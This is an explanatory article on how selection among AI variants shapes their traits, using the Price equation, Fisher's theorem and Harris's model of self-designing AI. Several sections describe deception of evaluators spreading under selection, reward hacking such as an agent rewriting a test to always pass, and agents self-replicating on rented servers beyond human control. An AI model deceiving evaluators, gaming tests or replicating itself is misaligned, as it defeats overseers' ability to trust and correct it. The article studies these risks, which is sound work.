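# Selecting AI systems for copying and deployment by fitness criteria

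## What it means to select AI systems

In artificial intelligence (AI), selection is the process by which people, or the conditions in which systems run, multiply some versions of a system and eliminate others. Developers usually build several versions, score them, and copy, release or discard each one according to its score. Customers also take part in selection when they choose one product over another, as do programmers when they download a published model and build on it. This process is similar enough to the breeding of plants and animals that researchers describe it in the vocabulary of evolutionary biology.

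Suppose a developer has ten variants of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read a software project, edit its files and run commands until it has repaired a bug. Variants are versions of an AI system from which a person or process selects. The developer gives all ten the same hundred bugs, counts the repairs, copies the best two variants and deletes the other eight. Three of the ten run the project's own tests before they submit a repair, and both winners are among those three. The share of variants with this trait therefore rises from 30 per cent to 100 per cent, although the developer never looked for the trait or edited a variant to produce it.

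### Three conditions for evolution

Three facts about the case produced that change: the variants differed from one another (variation), each copy resembled the variant it came from (heredity), and some variants left more copies than others (differential copying, or differences in fitness). In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) finds these three conditions at the core of the many short summaries that biologists and philosophers have written of what evolution by natural selection requires. The most cited version comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. According to Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, his 1970 wording still referred to the bodies and behaviour of organisms, while his 1985 wording kept only three abstract principles, each necessary and all three together sufficient.

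Each of these conditions is necessary. If the ten agents had been identical, deleting eight would only have reduced their number. If copying had scrambled the agents' instructions, the copies would have been no more likely than any other agent to run the tests. If the developer had chosen the two survivors at random, the mix might still have changed, but only by chance.

The conditions for natural selection do not mention genes or living matter. Hendrycks (2023) notes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that biologists recognised the role of DNA in inheritance only decades after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The Price equation, the standard formula for how a trait changes in a population, also has no term for genes. From this starting point, Hendrycks argues that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich reject much of that argument,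 but they agree that natural selection is a "substrate-neutral" process.

A population can meet the three conditions strongly or barely. Boudry and Friederich give computer viruses as a marginal case because, although some spread faster than others, most have no source of new variation. The developer's ten agents also lack a source of new variation. After one round only two variants remain, and copying them again produces no new ones. For improvement to accumulate, someone has to alter the copies, perhaps by rewriting their instructions, and then test them again.

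The fitness criterion is the score or rule that a chooser uses to keep, copy or discard variants, in this case the number of bugs an agent repaired. Fitness is how many copies or descendants a variant actually leaves, or what share of use or computing resources it gains. An agent that came third with 61 repairs, one fewer than the runner-up, did almost as well on the criterion but was not copied, so its fitness is zero. The top scorer can also have low fitness if a developer deletes it because it costs too much to run.

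### What a chooser can select, and what counts as a copy

A developer can copy many parts of an AI agent separately. The weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires in training and that determine its output. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. The prompt is the text that instructs the model, and the memory is what the agent has stored from earlier work. The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around a model that make it act as an agent. A developer can select any of these parts or the whole agent. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) give a similar list of what can persist from one version to the next: "prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code, or policies". They write that new variants arise when someone (or the system itself) rewrites, fine-tunes or merges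 these parts, or adds a tool.

Biologists have long debated a similar question, whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a distinction between replicators and interactors that cleared up part of the debate. A replicator is the thing that gets copied, such as a gene. An interactor is the thing that succeeds or fails in its environment, such as an individual deer. In the coding case, the interactor is the complete agent working on a bug, because only a complete agent can fix anything. The replicator may be much smaller. If the developer reuses the winning agent's prompt in next year's model, only the prompt has been copied, not the old weights. But the score measured the prompt and weights together, so it doesn't show that the prompt will do as well with different weights.

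Copying also takes several forms. The simplest is a new instance, which is another running copy of the same files. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is so easy to duplicate that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. A variant also multiplies when its owner deploys it more widely, when someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on new material) to create a modified descendant, or when a developer uses it as the base for a successor.

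How much resemblance heredity requires is a matter of definition, and most writers on AI require little. Hendrycks counts any similarity between one generation and the next, including when engineers train a new model from scratch but reuse the architecture, data and training environments of an earlier success. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) considers a possible symbiosis between families and their devices, and treats an AI device as having reproduced once its algorithms pass to the next generation of device. These loose definitions make the heredity condition easy to meet, but they also make fitness harder to measure. A model with few users but a thousand fine-tuned descendants has low fitness if we count users and high fitness if we count descendants, so anyone who claims that certain AI systems are "fittest" needs to state what they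 count as a copy.

A system together with its ancestors and descendants forms a lineage. AI lineages need not branch like a family tree, because engineers can merge two models into one and companies borrow methods from their rivals, so a trait can enter a lineage from outside. Bacteria do something similar when they take up genes from unrelated strains. Rana and Singh therefore recommend that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records that cover prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters and merges as well as models.

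### Selection and gradient descent

Most of what a language model can do comes from gradient descent, the procedure that sets its weights during training, and it works differently from the developer's choice among ten agents. Training begins with a single set of weights, θ. A loss function L measures how wrong the model's output is on the training examples. The procedure then computes the gradient ∇L, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose, and moves all the weights a small step the other way:

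θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here η is the step size. Training repeats this update many times. Each update slightly changes a single system and doesn't require eliminating competing versions.

Selection among finished variants starts with several systems and changes none of them. It requires a score for each system but no knowledge of why one scored higher. Ten scores carry far less information than a gradient with a value for each of a billion weights, but selection also works where no gradient exists. A gradient requires small numerical changes to have small, computable effects, and the words of a prompt or the code of a scaffold can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts. A developer can still write ten prompts or scaffolds and keep the best. Developers can also combine selection with gradient descent, since they can use gradient descent to produce each candidate.

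Hammond and colleagues liken gradient descent on one agent's loss to the development of a single organism from its genes to its adult form. The choices of developers, consumers and regulators determine which models people go on to use, copy or ban, and the comparison likens these choices to the forces that govern whether an organism survives and reproduces. The same behaviour can therefore have two different causes. An agent may flatter its users because of its own training, or flattering agents may be common because users abandoned the blunt ones.

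The comparison with organisms is imperfect. In most organisms, the traits an individual acquires during its life do not pass to its young through its genes, whereas copying an AI system's weights copies everything that training put into them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives this inheritance of acquired traits as one reason why AI could evolve faster than living things. Some agents also keep changing while they work. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. These changes occur within one system, and selection acts on them only when someone starts new agents from the refined state instead of from other states.

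Researchers use the term "selection pressure" in different senses. Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures broadly, as forces that shape how a system adapts to the demands of its environment, and on that definition they call gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. A narrower definition, on which a selection pressure is a tendency of the environment or the chooser to favour variants with a given trait, better fits the choice among variants. Gradient descent applies no selection pressure in this narrower sense, because it has no variants to choose among. Selection pressure differs from competition on either definition. Hammond and colleagues note that agents may compete hard without the competition selecting anything, if nothing in the setting can adapt.

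### Three settings

Selection is most orderly in a search loop, where a program automates what the developer did by hand. The program generates variants, scores them, keeps some as parents, makes altered copies of those and repeats the process. Computer scientists have used such "genetic algorithms" since the 1960s. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry's contribution to a dispute, describes a recent example called the Darwin Gödel Machine. This program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version on collections of programming problems. The people who built the loop set the fitness criterion by choosing these problems, since the results largely determine which agents become parents.

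When variants interact, the success of each depends on the others, which makes the outcome of selection less predictable. An agent that always cooperates may do well among cooperators and badly among cheats, so no fixed score describes how good it is. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, meaning that the success of a behaviour varies with how common it is. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment of this kind by Vallinder and Hughes (2024). Agents built on one language model played a repeated game in which cooperation benefits the group but selfishness benefits the individual, and later generations could inherit the strategies of agents that had done well. The experimenters fixed the rules of the game and of inheritance, but how well a strategy did depended partly on the other players.

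In release and reuse, no program carries out the selection, and there may be no clear generations. A company decides which of its candidate models to publish, customers decide which to pay for, and a regulator may forbid one. Where a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the necessary hardware can copy and modify them. Hendrycks illustrates this kind of selection with web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer as more and more websites failed to work in it, Chrome spread, and Microsoft then built its replacement browser on the technology underlying Chrome. The people choosing between models want different things, so a model can be fit in one market and vanish from another.

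### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

The three settings differ in how much control people have over the outcome. Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI and robotics researcher Luc Steels based a paper on that difference, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 April 2026. The paper is about "evolvable AI", which its abstract (reprinted by The Living Library) defines as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". The abstract distinguishes two ways this could happen.

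In a breeder scenario, humans set the fitness criterion and control copying, much as a farmer decides which cattle to breed. The coding agents fit this scenario, as does a search loop whose designers wrote the tests. Like the farmer, the humans don't need to understand how the agents work inside or foresee everything that comes with the chosen trait.

In an ecosystem scenario, no human sets the selection criterion. Systems are selected in an open environment by how well they persist and spread, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains for general readers. Boudry quotes the paper's phrase that "fitness functions are emergent, rather than human-determined". The paper's examples include Tierra, an artificial world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The word "ecosystem" means that no one chooses which programs get copied. It does not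 imply that any have escaped, since people wrote Tierra and kept it inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Boudry and Friederich draw much the same distinction between "domestication" and systems "going feral".

The people who set the criterion may not be the ones who control copying. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people still do the selecting, but no single person sets the criterion and the developer cannot recall the copies. Sources also differ on whether AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution. According to Open Forum, current AI models do, since people copy them, they vary, and some variants are reused more than others. In its announcement of the paper, the research centre says only that systems "may soon" fulfil all the criteria for genuine Darwinian evolution. The ten coding agents already meet the three minimal conditions, so the centre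 must have stricter criteria in mind.

The opening case would move from one scenario to the other if the agents could rent servers, start altered copies of themselves there and pay the bills with money they earned. The developer might still run the hundred-bug test every week, but the number of copies would depend on income and on how long each copy stayed switched on. The test score would matter only so far as it affected these two things. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that once AI systems can replicate with heritable variation, the way to the ecosystem scenario is open.

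## How selection changes a population

The developer who copied two of ten coding agents raised the share that run a project's own tests from 30 to 100 per cent. That change is easy to follow because each agent either ran the tests or didn't. Most traits come in degrees, and copies often differ from the variant they came from. George Price's equation handles all of these cases. He presented it in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) as part of a mathematical treatment of "selection in general", and one of his examples involves no reproduction. If the chance of passing a course depends on a student's IQ, and IQs hardly change during the course, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enrolled and those who passed.

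### The Price equation

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation by matching every member of a new generation to one parent. Each parent i makes up a share qᵢ of the old generation and has a trait value zᵢ, such as how often it deceives its users. Its offspring make up a share qᵢ′ of the new generation and have an average trait value zᵢ′. The parent's relative fitness is wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ. If a variant makes up a quarter of one generation and its copies make up half of the next, its relative fitness is 2. The average of w across the population is always 1, because the shares in each generation add up to 1. The difference between the offspring's average trait value and their parent's trait value is Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ.

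The mean of the trait is Σqᵢzᵢ before selection and Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ after it. Replacing qᵢ′ with qᵢwᵢ, and zᵢ′ with zᵢ + Δzᵢ, gives the change in the mean:

Δz̄ = Σqᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σqᵢzᵢ

Multiplying out the first sum and regrouping gives:

Δz̄ = (Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ) + ΣqᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The bracket contains the mean of the product wz minus the mean of z. Since the mean of w is 1, this is the same as the mean of the product minus the product of the means, which is the definition of a covariance. Writing E for an average over the parents, the result is the Price equation:

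Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance, or selection term, is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait and the number of copies are unrelated. The second term, the transmission term, measures how far offspring differ from their parents on average. It weights each parent by its number of offspring, so a parent with none contributes nothing.

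### A rise in deception that nobody selected for

Suppose a developer has four equally common variants of an agent and uses each variant's score on a task to decide how many copies to make of it. The developer never measures deception. The variants deceive their users in 10, 10, 30 and 50 per cent of cases, and the developer makes 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies of them, respectively. The average number of copies is 1, so each variant's relative fitness equals its number of copies.

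| Variant | Copies (w) | Deception rate (z) | w − 1 | z − 25 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10% | −1 | −15 | 15 |
| B | 1 | 10% | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 30% | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 50% | +1 | +25 | 25 |

The mean deception rate starts at (10 + 10 + 30 + 50)/4 = 25 per cent. The next generation contains one copy of B, one of C and two of D, so its mean is (10 + 30 + 50 + 50)/4 = 35 per cent. The covariance is the average of the last column, (15 + 0 + 0 + 25)/4 = 10 percentage points. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero and the covariance accounts for the whole rise.

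If the developer now retrains the two copies of D until they deceive in 30 per cent of cases, the selection term is still 10 points, because the numbers of copies have not changed. But the transmission term is now 2 × (−20)/4 = −10 points, so the mean stays at 25 per cent. An observer who looked only at the mean would miss that selection had pushed deception up and retraining had pushed it down by the same amount.

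The covariance doesn't show why D left more copies. Deception may have raised its task score, or D may have been a better agent that also happened to deceive. The effect on the next generation is the same either way, but a developer who catches the lies when scoring tasks would remove D's advantage only if deception had raised its score.

D may also have been lucky. Gardner removes luck from the selection term by averaging each parent's fitness over all possible outcomes. If the developer had chosen the numbers of copies at random, this choice would still have raised deception by 10 points, but the average effect over all possible choices would be zero.

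The equation also does not predict what happens next. Price showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit straight line of fitness against the trait. In the example, the variance is 275 and the slope is about 0.036 copies per percentage point of deception. The variance in the new generation happens to be 275 again, so with the same slope the mean would rise by another 10 points, to 45 per cent. But the equation does not imply that the slope will stay the same, and the slope could change sign if the developer changes the task. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which applies the equation to songs, calls this limitation "dynamical insufficiency".

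Some critics think the equation is therefore empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer's joke that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. In reply, Gardner agrees that the equation follows from definitions alone and predicts nothing by itself, but he values it as a general definition of selection. It is mainly useful to developers as a way to calculate how much of a change came from choosing among variants and how much from altering them. The calculation uses a record of each variant's trait, number of copies and parent.

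### Fisher's theorem

In 1930, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which equates the rate at which fitness increases with the genetic variance in fitness. He compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, wrote that it had long been a mystery how Fisher derived the theorem and what exactly he meant by it.

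A simple version follows from the Price equation when the trait in question is fitness itself. Let Wᵢ be the number of copies that variant i leaves and W̄ the average number, so that wᵢ = Wᵢ/W̄. If every copy inherits its parent's W exactly, the transmission term is zero and:

ΔW̄ = Cov(W/W̄, W) = Var(W)/W̄

In the deception example, the numbers of copies were 0, 1, 1 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. If each copy is then copied as many times as its parent was, the next generation's numbers are 1, 1, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1.5. Mean fitness has risen by 0.5, which equals the variance. A variance can't be negative, so under these assumptions selection can't lower mean fitness.

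Fisher's theorem refers to genetic variance because offspring inherit only some of what made their parents successful. *The Price Equation Program* divides fitness into a part that depends on an inherited factor and a remainder that offspring do not inherit. Only the variance of the inherited part carries over into the next generation. If an agent scored well because it ran on a faster server, its copies do not inherit that advantage when they run elsewhere.

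On the modern reading, the theorem covers only the change in mean fitness that selection causes by altering how common different genes are, and leaves out everything in the transmission term. The theorem therefore stays true when offspring differ greatly from their parents, but it no longer guarantees that mean fitness will rise. If changes in the offspring are mostly harmful, the transmission term is negative and can outweigh the variance.

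### Survival of the flattest

Large differences between parents and offspring also affect which variants win. Suppose two coding agents rewrite their own scaffolds each time they multiply. The first makes ten copies per round, but rewriting breaks six of them, leaving 4 that work. The second makes six copies, but its code tolerates changes better, so on average one copy in ten breaks and 5.4 work. If the agents start out equally common and these rates hold, the second agent's descendants outnumber the first's by about twenty to one after ten rounds.

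Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest". The name comes from picturing fitness as height on a landscape where similar designs lie close together. The first agent sits on a narrow peak, where any small step leads to a steep drop. The second sits on a lower but broader hill. *Quasispecies Made Simple* explains that in living things such flat areas arise when many related gene sequences produce the same body or behaviour, so a mutation from one to another does no harm.

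Much of the evidence comes from Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes experiments by Wilke and colleagues on pairs of programs that shared an ancestor but had adapted to different mutation rates. The program adapted to the low rate was fitter, but the other always won when the experimenters raised the mutation rate far enough. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* reports that biologists later extended these experiments to viruses that infect bacteria. The experiment in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* is closer to AI, since its organisms are neural networks that copy themselves. Lethal mutations became rarer during the run, while neutral and slightly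 harmful ones became more common, so the population had moved to a flatter part of the fitness landscape.

The flattest variant, which wins in these experiments, looks less fit when judged by its first batch of copies. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that fitness includes robustness to mutation as well as speed of copying. If fitness is the number of descendants a variant leaves over several generations, the flattest variant was the fittest from the start.

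Kenneth Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (April 2026) contains a formula for the trade-off between height and flatness. It assumes a bell-shaped peak with height f₀ and width s², random mutations with variance σ², and designs that can vary in d independent directions. A population on the peak spreads out until its own variance is c, and from then on it multiplies in each generation by:

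λ = f₀ · (s²/(s² + c))^(d/2), where c = (σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²s²))/2

With σ² = 1 and d = 2, a narrow peak with height 2 and s² = 2 has c = 2. The population there grows by a factor of 2 × 2/4 = 1 per generation, so its size stays constant. For a broad peak with height 1.6 and s² = 6, c is 3 and the factor is 1.6 × 6/9, or about 1.07, so the population on the lower peak grows faster. If mutations were very small, the penalty would almost vanish for both peaks and the population on the higher peak would grow faster.

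### Harris's model of self-designing AI

The main part of Harris's paper is about AI systems that design their own successors. DNA mutations are random, and they are roughly reversible because a later mutation can undo an earlier one. A program that designs its successor makes directed changes, and Harris assumes that its lineage never returns to an earlier program. He therefore represents the possible programs as a directed tree, with one initial program at the root and arrows from each program to the successors it might design.

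The model has two main ingredients. The first is Q, the set of design probabilities, where Q(m|n) is the probability that program n designs program m as its successor. These probabilities depend on the programs, and humans do not control them. The second is the fitness function f, which humans do control by deciding how much computing power to give each program. In each generation the amount y of program n grows by a factor of f(n) and is then divided among n's possible successors:

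y(m, next generation) = Q(m|n) · f(n) · y(n, this generation)

Humans can withhold resources from a program or make more copies of it, but they can choose only among designs that the programs produce. The simplest case in which fitness falls is a tree of designs where every program designs a single successor that is less fit than itself. Mean fitness then declines in every generation, and the fitness function can't prevent this because there is no better design to select.

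Mean fitness can also fall when there is a choice of successors. Suppose the root designs two successors with equal probability. The successor on branch A has a fitness of 3, but all of its descendants have a fitness of 1. Every program on branch B has a fitness of 2. Mean fitness in the first generation after the root is 2.5. In the next generation, branch A grows to 60 per cent of the population, but its programs now have a fitness of 1, so the mean drops to 1.4. Branch B takes over in later generations and the mean climbs towards 2, never returning to 2.5. The Price equation accounts for the drop from 2.5 to 1.4 with a selection term of +0.1 (the variance divided by the mean, 0.25/2.5, as in Fisher's theorem) and a transmission term of −1.2.

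### The lineage exponent

In this tree a program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its lineage will do. Harris measures the long-run success of a lineage with the lineage exponent. Let Z(n, s) be the total amount of program that descends from one unit of program n after s generations. The lineage exponent is the limit of its s-th root:

g(n) = lim Z(n, s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A lineage's exponent is the average factor by which it multiplies per generation over the long run. The first program on branch A has 3 units of descendants after one generation and still has 3 after a thousand. Its exponent is 1, because the thousandth root of 3 is almost exactly 1. The first program on branch B has 2ˢ units after s generations, so its exponent is 2.

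Harris proves that a descendant's exponent is never higher than its ancestor's. The descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's, so the ancestor's must grow at least as fast in the long run. If every program has an exponent, the lineage of any program whose exponent is below the root's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. This happens to Branch A even though it began with the fittest program in the tree. Some search methods that breed agents try to estimate how promising an agent's lineage is instead of relying on the agent's own score.

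One of Harris's examples shows how strict this selection can be. Each program has two possible successors, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit, and these steps up or down halve in size with each generation. The root has a fitness of 1, and the best line of descent approaches 2. A lineage that takes a single step down can never fully recover through later steps up. Only the line that always steps up keeps an exponent of 2, so any program with even one downward step in its ancestry belongs to a lineage that will die out.

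The exponent doesn't always exist. If a lineage alternates between stretches of fitness 1 and fitness 2, and each stretch is far longer than all the earlier ones together, its average growth never converges. Harris then uses an upper and a lower exponent. A trait whose upper exponent exceeds that of the rest of the population will repeatedly grow to almost the whole population, but the rest may also recover repeatedly.

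### Locked copies and convergence

Harris looks for conditions under which fitness increases and stays high. The weaker condition, η-preservation, requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. A program could satisfy this by sometimes proposing itself as its successor. If this condition holds, the running geometric mean of fitness eventually stays at or above η times f*, where f* is the upper limit of the fitness that programs in the tree can reach. With η = 0.1, this lower bound is only a tenth of f*, and ordinary mean fitness may keep rising and falling forever.

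Under the stronger condition, η-locking, every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies of itself. If this condition holds and f* is finite and above zero, mean fitness converges to f*, and the share of programs with fitness close to f* approaches 100 per cent.

For example, if f* is 2 and η is 0.1, some program in the tree has a fitness of at least 1.9, and its locked copies multiply by at least 1.9 in every generation. Unlocked programs have a fitness of at most 2, and at least a tenth of their offspring are locked, so the unlocked part of the population grows by a factor of at most 1.8. Locked copies with a fitness below 1.9 also multiply more slowly. The locked copies at or above 1.9 therefore take over, and the same argument works for any threshold closer to 2. In the two-branch tree,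 locking would preserve copies of the program with fitness 3, and mean fitness would rise to 3 instead of settling at 2.

The theorem requires that a locked copy's fitness never change. Real fitness criteria do change. For example, a developer may replace a test with a harder one, and a locked copy that scored well on the old test may do badly on the new one. Convergence also depends on fitness having an upper limit. Without one, a new program may be so successful that its offspring vastly outnumber all earlier locked copies, even though most of those offspring are useless. The share of the population with zero fitness can then repeatedly come close to 1 − η, even as mean fitness reaches ever higher values.

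### When high fitness is bad for people

These results don't imply that the surviving programs benefit anyone. Harris calls a program's value to people its utility and treats it as uncertain, since people may be unable to judge a program even when they know its fitness and source code. He writes μ(f) for the average utility of programs with fitness f. If μ is continuous and bounded, locking and a finite f* make the population's expected utility converge to μ(f*), the average utility of the programs with the highest fitness. This outcome is good for people only if high fitness goes with high utility.

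The result can fail if utility has no lower bound, even when fitter programs are always more useful. Harris's example is a utility equal to the logarithm of fitness, which falls to minus infinity as fitness approaches zero. Almost every program may have a fitness near f* while a dwindling minority does unlimited damage. If the share of bad programs halves in each generation but the harm each would do triples, the expected harm grows by half in each generation. Harris uses this case to represent the possibility that a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe. A high average score does not rule that out, because one program in a million barely affects the average.

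His second result concerns deception. He describes each program by two features, its capability c and its strategy d for deceiving evaluators, and assumes that the two make separate contributions to fitness:

f(c, d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

He also assumes that programs pass on capability and deception independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing a capable successor. Under these assumptions, with locking and a finite f*, the population converges to the highest reachable fitness contributions from both capability and deception, because their sum is at its maximum only when each part is. If capability can add up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 2, the best total is 12, and a fully capable but honest program reaches only 10.

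A larger gain from deception speeds up this process but does not change its outcome. If honest programs have a fitness of 10 and deceptive ones 12, the ratio of honest to deceptive programs falls to about 2.6 per cent of its starting value in twenty generations. If deception adds only 0.1 to fitness, the ratio takes about seventy generations to halve, but it still approaches zero.

Harris suggests that developers could reduce this pressure by basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as automated benchmarks, instead of human judgement. A program gains nothing by misleading a human evaluator who has no say in how many copies it leaves. He concedes that this would not stop reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. An agent could still rewrite a test so that it always passes.

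### How much depends on the assumptions

The prediction that both features reach their maximum depends on the features being independent. Suppose a program has ten units of effort to divide between capability and deception, and each unit spent on capability adds 1 to fitness. Selection favours programs that put everything into capability if a unit spent on deception adds 0.5, but everything into deception if it adds 1.5. The second outcome is worse than Harris's result because the programs also lose capability.

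Capability and deception might also be correlated, perhaps because both draw on an understanding of what people expect. Selection for capability alone would then raise the deception rate through the covariance term, as in the example of the four variants. This weakens the case for objective criteria, which remove the reward for fooling a human judge but leave in place any correlation between deception and the abilities that the benchmark rewards.

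Harris lists several other simplifications. His programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another's strategies, and a program cannot combine code from two lineages. Developers already run systems whose agents communicate. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In that account, roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once for about 88 hours, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats division of labour and specialisation among agents as one of three ways AI could repeatedly improve itself.

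The proof that a lineage's prospects can never improve assumes that everything a program's descendants achieve lies on its own branch of the tree. Communication undermines this assumption. If an agent on a failing branch can copy a method from a successful one, its lineage may recover. If agents interact, selection may also be frequency-dependent, with no fixed f* for the population to approach. In *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, Vallier (2025) sets out to fill this gap with a theory of populations whose members both choose strategically and multiply according to their performance.

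Harris's programs also cannot change how they design successors in response to the state of the population. Lo and Zhao's model relaxes a related restriction by letting an agent decide how many variants of itself to try. In each generation, only one of two actions succeeds, and it is the same one for everybody. A lineage whose members all choose the same action eventually dies out, so the lineage that grows fastest in the long run divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. Lo and Zhao change the first action's chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent and measure how long the population takes to eliminate 99 per cent of the loss in growth caused by its old behaviour. At the start, one member in 10,000 has the behaviour suited to the new odds.

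With selection alone, this takes about 145 generations. If the others can also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing on what they learned, it takes 22. If they also try one variant of themselves before learning, it takes about 6. In terms of the Price equation, the first population changes only through the selection term, while most of the change in the other two comes through the transmission term.

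This speed is an advantage only if the agents are aiming at the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao prove that agents approach an evaluator's wrong target just as fast as the right one, and that trying more variants gets them there sooner. Selection can still correct the population, because the lineage with the right behaviour still grows faster in the real environment, but the correction is slow when the error is small. If the evaluator's target is 55 per cent instead of 60, their formulas imply that the agents cut their distance from the wrong target (measured as lost growth) by a factor of 100 about every six generations, while selection takes roughly 450 generations to cut the population's real loss by the same factor.

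Even this slow correction requires that some lineage already has the right behaviour and that lineages multiply according to their real success. In Harris's model, they multiply according to a fitness function that humans set. If developers use the same faulty test to guide the agents' search and to allocate computing power, selection reinforces the error.

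## How fitness is measured, and how the measures err

A developer copies agents according to their scores, so an error in the scores changes which agents multiply. In the example of the ten coding agents, the developer kept the runner-up, which repaired 62 of 100 bugs, and deleted the agent that repaired 61. On a new set of a hundred bugs, either agent's score would typically change by about five repairs, so a gap of one repair is almost no evidence of which agent is better. Using more bugs would shrink this error but would not help with a fault in the test itself, such as a check that rejects correct repairs.

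### What the measures take in and return

| Measure | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | A pass or fail on each task | The share of tasks passed |
| Score per unit of cost | A score and the money, time or computing power spent | For example, repairs per dollar |
| Length of task completed | Passes and fails on tasks of known length | The task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent |
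| Preference | A judge's choices between pairs of answers | The share of comparisons won |
| Novelty | A description of each variant's behaviour | The distance from the most similar variants |
| Relative rating | The results of contests between variants | One number per variant |

Success rate and repairs per dollar can favour different variants. Suppose one agent repairs 60 of 100 bugs for $120 and another repairs 50 for $25. The first has the higher success rate, but the second makes 2 repairs per dollar, while the first makes 0.5. A third agent that attempts only the ten easiest bugs and repairs them all for a total of $1 makes 10 repairs per dollar, the highest ratio of the three, despite repairing the fewest bugs. A developer who selects on this ratio therefore also needs to set a minimum success rate.

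The non-profit evaluation group METR measures how long a task a model can complete, using tasks for which it has estimated how long a skilled person would take. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this "50% time horizon" is the time a person would need, and the model may run for a much shorter or longer time. The estimates can be rough. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR gave a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

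Preference comparisons are useful for work that no automatic test can check, such as a letter or a summary. A person or another language model compares the outputs and picks the better one. The share of comparisons a variant wins depends on the judge's taste and on the competing systems, so a variant can score higher by producing output that flatters the judge or by being compared with weaker systems.

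Novelty does not measure quality at all. A search program describes each variant's behaviour in numbers, such as how many files it edits and how often it runs tests, and computes the average distance to the k most similar variants found so far:

novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k

If an agent's three nearest neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2 and 6, its novelty is the average, 3. Developers use novelty to keep unusual designs that might lead to better ones, but an agent that fails in a new way also scores well.

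### The winner's curse

Suppose that ten agents are equally good. Each solves any given task with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and all ten attempt 500 tasks. The standard error of a score, which is the typical distance between the score and the agent's true level, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the centre. The highest score among the ten agents should therefore be about 53.4 per cent, 3.4 points above that agent's true level. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay.

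The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. It is about 5.6 points for the best of a hundred equally capable agents and about 7.2 for the best of a thousand. It shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so a developer would need about 5,900 tasks to reduce it to 1 point for the best of ten.

If the agents really are equal, the only harm in copying the luckiest is that the copies will do worse than its score suggested. The noise does more harm when the agents differ. If one agent truly solves 52 per cent of tasks and the other nine solve 50 per cent, the better agent comes first in only about three out of ten such tests.

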